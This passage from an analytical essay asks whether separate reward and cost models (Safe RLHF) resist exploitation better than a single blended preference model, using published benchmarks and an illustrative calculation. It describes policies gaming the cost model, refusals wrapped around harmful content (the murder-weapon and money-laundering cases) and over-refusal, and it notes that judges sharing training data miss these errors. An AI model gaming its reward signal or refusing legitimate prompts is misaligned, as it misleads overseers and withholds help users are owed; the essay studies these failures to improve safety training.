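| 8 harmlessness tests | 30.5% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| XSTest, model should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, model should answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

(The XSTest rows are two of the eight harmlessness tests. Some of the other tests offer more than two answers, so chance is below 50% on those.)

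The mixed models scored only one point lower on helpfulness than the helpfulness specialists, but ten points lower on harmlessness than the harmlessness specialists. On XSTest, neither kind of specialist distinguished harmless prompts from harmful ones. The helpfulness models nearly always preferred an answer and the harmlessness models nearly always preferred a refusal, so each averaged a little over 50% across the two kinds of prompt. The mixed models averaged 75%, which suggests they had at least partly learned when to refuse.

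A developer using two models would add their scores, which Tanwar and Atanasova didn't test. If one model always favours answering and the other always favours refusing, the result on each prompt depends on λ and the size of the two score gaps. The combination might do better or worse than the mixed model. Safe RLHF's cost model may also behave differently from these harmlessness specialists, because it learned from safe or unsafe labels on each response as well as from comparisons.

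Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons causing the interference. For each specialist, they selected the 10% of neurons most active on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% when neurons were picked at random within each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one quality lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

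They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model, to see whether the two copies pushed its choices the same way. Scores ranged from −1, if the copies always pushed in opposite directions, to +1, if they always pushed in the same direction. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons scored −0.50 and randomly chosen neurons +0.375. On helpfulness tests, the scores were −0.04 and +0.09, too close to zero to show much. So the evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons is reasonably good for safety judgements but weak for helpfulness.

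Two separate networks avoid that competition. The models in the study were very small, though, and Anthropic had earlier found that larger preference models handled mixed data better. If the interference comes from limited capacity, it may matter much less at 7 billion parameters.

Larger models also show some tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, tested 19 models as judges of answers to about 3,200 prompts, most of them from real users. Among the best ten models, the rankings on helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. For example, Starling-RM-34B was among the best on harmlessness but only moderate on helpfulness, and Eurus-RM-7B was the reverse.

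Some of the negative correlation comes from choosing the ten best models by overall score, because a model that is weak on one quality gets into the top ten only if it is strong on the other. The correlation also depends on the test format. In the published scores, those ten models have a rank correlation of about −0.67 when they must pick the best of several answers and about +0.08 when they compare two. Across all 19 models, the correlation is about +0.67, so models that judge helpfulness well usually judge harm well too.

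Still, the *RMB* scores support a practical argument for separate models, since a developer could pair the best reward model from one maker with the best cost model from another. GPT-4o, the best single judge, did about as well as such a pair of trained models would, but it is far larger and more expensive to run during training.

### How much error training can exploit

The third claim can be examined with a simple calculation. It is an illustration with invented error sizes, not a published result.

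Consider the answers the reference policy might give to one prompt, and assume that all scores are normally distributed. The learned reward r is true helpfulness plus an error with variance σ_r², and the learned cost c is true harm plus an error with variance σ_c². The errors are independent of each other and of the true scores. Training to the optimum at a fixed λ multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^((r−λc)/β). For normally distributed scores, this moves the average of any quantity X by exactly

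covariance(X, r − λc) / β.

Now let X be the error in the cost score. It appears in r − λc with a factor of −λ, so its covariance with the combined score is −λσ_c². The error averages zero before training and −λσ_c²/β afterwards. The learned cost is therefore too low by λσ_c²/β on average, and a policy that exactly meets the limit on learned cost exceeds that limit on true cost by the same amount.

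The same step applied to the reward shows that training inflates it by σ_r²/β. Together, the two errors overstate the combined score by

(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²) / β.

A blended model with error variance σ_b² overstates its score by σ_b²/β. Suppose β = 1, each separate model has an error variance of 0.3, and the blended model, trained on noisier labels, has an error variance of 0.5.

| λ | Overstatement, two models | Overstatement, blended model | True cost above learned cost |
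|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Two models are harder to exploit than one blended model at λ = 0.5 but easier to exploit at λ = 1, even though each is more accurate than the blended model. The combined score contains both models' errors, and λ scales those of the harm model. Separation therefore doesn't guarantee less exploitation, but it helps if the separate models are much more accurate or if harm needs only a small weight.

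The table compares absolute amounts, but a larger λ also widens the true differences between answers. If true helpfulness and true harm each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, 23% of the measured gain from training against two models is false at any λ. On dangerous prompts, though, more helpful answers tend to be more harmful. If the correlation between true helpfulness and true harm is 0.5, the false share rises to 33% at λ = 0.5 and 38% at λ = 1, because subtracting the cost from the reward partly cancels the true differences but not the independent errors. A blended score loses true differences in the same way, so this is not a reason to prefer either design.

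The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for Safe RLHF, which builds both models from LLaMA-7B and trains them on the same responses. If the reward model overestimates the helpfulness of long, detailed answers and the cost model overestimates their harm, the errors partly cancel in r − λc. A covariance of 0.1 between the errors lowers the overstatement at λ = 1 from 0.6 to 0.4. If a polite, apologetic tone makes the reward model overestimate helpfulness and the cost model underestimate harm, the errors add together, and a covariance of −0.1 raises the overstatement to 0.8.

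The cost model's errors probably also vary in size across kinds of harm. Zhou and colleagues found that the best judges were fairly consistent in accuracy across types of helpfulness task but varied widely across types of harm. On sexual topics, some were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance, and all were weak on privacy and intellectual property. Training would exploit the cost model most in the categories where it is least accurate, and an average error variance would not show this.

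Safe RLHF's normalization limits the problem somewhat. Its effective KL coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2, so the understatement of true cost can't exceed 2σ_c²/β however high λ goes. In the example, the understatement at λ = 4 would be 0.48 instead of 1.2. But Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1, which would make every figure in the table ten times larger if training ran to its optimum, though it stops well before that.

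Raising λ a little doesn't fully correct for the error. If true harm has a variance of 1 in this example, λ must be 30% higher than its value from training to keep true cost at the limit. The size of the correction depends on σ_c², which a developer can estimate only from fresh human labels on the trained model's answers.

### What a satisfied limit does and doesn't stop

Dai and colleagues credit the adjustable multiplier λ, which falls once the policy meets the cost limit, with preventing overoptimization of the cost model. This is consistent with the calculation, in which the understatement of cost is proportional to λ and disappears when λ is zero. A blended model has no such multiplier. Its score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, so training keeps optimizing against its estimate of harm throughout the run, and only β or early stopping limits this.

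Using two models gives only partial protection against exploitation. If the cost limit binds, λ settles above zero and the policy keeps exploiting the cost model's errors at a constant level. The reward model's score has no limit. The reward model's annotators ignored harm, so among answers with equally low learned costs, training favours the most helpful ones, including harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scored as safe.

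*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* provides evidence that a capped score can still be misleading. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges and three proxy reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. One of the methods tested, constrained PPO, finds the proxy score at which overoptimization seems to begin, then uses a multiplier to hold the score below that point. The proxy score stayed near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Many policies with the same average proxy score differ in true quality.

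This was a limit on a single reward model, while Safe RLHF's limit is on harm, so the result carries over only by analogy. But the mechanism is the same. The answers may still be getting more harmful even when the cost model's average score stays constant.

The researchers trained each proxy both to score answers and to predict the next token in its training data, so they could detect answers containing tokens that the data didn't support. The proxy and the gold model preferred the same answer 75.91% of the time when answers had no such tokens, but only 58.10% of the time, not far above chance, when they did. Answers with unsupported tokens became more common as training went on. Groups of four reward models didn't solve the problem, even when the method used the lowest of their scores or penalized disagreement, probably because all four overrated the same unfamiliar answers. This makes it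 less likely that a cost model will catch what a reward model misses when both learned from the same responses.

The same set-up could compare two models with one. A gold model for helpfulness and another for harm would label the same response pairs. One run would train a reward model and a cost model on those labels. The other would train one blended model on the same number of pairs, using preferences computed from both gold scores at a chosen weight. Comparing the gold scores at equal KL divergence would show which design is exploited more. Repeating the test with noisier overall preferences would show how much the result depends on label noise. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Tanwar and Atanasova ran such a comparison. The behaviour-supported method has so far been tested with only one reward model at a time, and extending it to several is future work.

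### Refusals that still contain harmful content

Before the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the researchers attacked their own models and sorted the successful attacks into four types. Three relied on the model's tendency to follow instructions, for example by asking it to play a role or include a set phrase. In the fourth, which they call partial harmfulness, the model refused and gave harmful information in the same answer. When asked about the ideal weapon for a murder, Beaver-v1 said it couldn't answer, named some weapons and described what would make one ideal, and then refused again.

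Pandit and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model trained with Safe RLHF was asked how to launder money through a business. The model said this was illegal and advised against it, then mentioned a way to do it.

Answers of this shape are what one would expect from a policy that has to satisfy two separate scorers. The refusal can lower the cost score and the content can raise the helpfulness score. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give the three answers from the earlier example or a refusal wrapped around the instructions, and the cost model wrongly passes the wrapped version. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the ideal policy is:

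| Answer | Reward | Learned cost | True cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16.7% |
| Refusal wrapped around the instructions | 1.5 | −1 | 2 | 45.5% |
| Safe and useful | 1 | −1 | −1 | 27.6% |
| Flat refusal | −1 | −3 | −3 | 10.2% |

The learned cost averages −0.70, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero. The true cost averages +0.66, and 62% of answers are harmful.

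Dai and colleagues don't give the scores for Beaver-v1's answer, so it isn't certain that the cost model rated it safe. They describe partial harmfulness as an intermediate stage in making a model both more helpful and more harmless, and an undertrained model could produce such an answer without exploiting anything. A blended model could also wrongly rate an answer as safe because it starts with a refusal. But a blended model trained on overall preferences might score the harmful instructions lower, because its annotators could count the harm against them, while a separate reward model is designed to score them without deducting for harm.

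New data appears to have helped. The researchers added successful attacks to the prompts for the next rounds, and Beaver-v3 refused the murder question without naming any weapons. However, the reason it gave, that possessing a weapon used in a crime is illegal, doesn't address the question.

### Over-refusal

A policy can also exploit a cost model by refusing too often, since refusing is an easy way to get a low cost. Tests of Safe RLHF models on XSTest suggest that this happens but isn't extreme. The model refused 3.2% of the harmless prompts in Kim and colleagues' test, and human reviewers in Pandit and colleagues' study judged that it mishandled 11.6% of them. The two teams used different judges, and Kim and colleagues retrained the model themselves, so the true rate could fall outside this range.

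In both tests, the models also failed on harmful prompts about as often as they over-refused, or more often. The failure rates were 15.5% in the first test and 10.5% in the second. A tighter cost limit would probably reduce these failures but cause more refusals.

Neither test included a policy trained with PPO on an overall preference. The mixed reward models of Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that such a policy could also over-refuse, since they scored the refusal higher on 36% of the XSTest prompts that deserved an answer. Those models were small and the harmlessness half of their data favoured refusals, so the figure is better evidence about the effect of that data than about blended models in general. A cost model trained on that half alone would be far worse, because the models trained only on harmlessness scored the refusal higher 94% of the time. Separating helpfulness from harmlessness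 puts this bias in the cost model, where λ can reduce or increase its effect, but does not remove it.

### Judges that share the training data

People or other models found the over-refusal and wrapped refusals by reading the answers. A judge trained on the same data as the models it grades can miss the errors that training exploited. Later studies have often used the unified Beaver models as judges, though these share responses, annotators and guidelines with the models that guided each round of training.

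In the calculation above, the true cost at λ = 1 is 0.30 higher than the learned cost. Suppose such a judge is a second cost model whose errors are just as large as the first model's and have a correlation of 0.8 with them. Training against the first model then makes the judge's estimate 0.24 too low, which is only 0.06 above the learned cost. Comparing the two estimates would therefore reveal a fifth of the gap between the true and learned costs, whereas a judge with uncorrelated errors would reveal all of it.

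Safe RLHF's lead in helpfulness over SafeDPO fits this pattern, since it appeared only when the first-round Beaver models were the judges.

GPT-4 doesn't share the annotators' data, but its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness tend to move together. The instructions from Dai and colleagues add to this. For harmlessness, they told GPT-4 to give a higher score to a response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and to expect more helpful content from responses that were already safe. Its harmlessness ratings therefore partly reward helpfulness. This would have favored the model trained on overall preferences, which had become more helpful, so it doesn't explain that model's weaker harmlessness result.

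*RMB* has a similar dependence. Zhou and colleagues took its labels from GPT-4 Turbo, and the top-ranked model is GPT-4o, from the same developer. In a sample of pairs, people agreed with the GPT-4 labels on 75.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 78.0% of harmlessness comparisons. People usually agree with one another about as often, but GPT-4o may share the remaining errors in the labels.

Human judges avoid the errors that learned models share, but they cost much more and can still follow the same guidelines as the people who labelled the training data. The judges who found 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers harmful used the same 14 harm categories as the labellers, so neither group would count a kind of harm outside those categories.

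### How developers combine the two signals

Developers have used both designs. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT labellers for a single ranking that put helpfulness first. Anthropic trained one preference model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 500 public reward models trained on the data Anthropic released, though the count doesn't show how many used both kinds of comparison. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of the other design, in which separate models score different qualities and the developer sets their weights by hand. All three developers described this work in 2022 or 2023, so it is weak evidence of how they train current models.

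Separate models have a practical benefit whether or not they are harder to exploit. A developer who decides that a blended model gives too little weight to harm has to collect new preferences or change the mixture of data, then retrain the reward model. With separate models, the developer can change the cost limit or λ and repeat only the policy training. The developer can also check each model against people's judgements of a single quality, which makes it easier to tell which of the two models a policy has learned to exploit.
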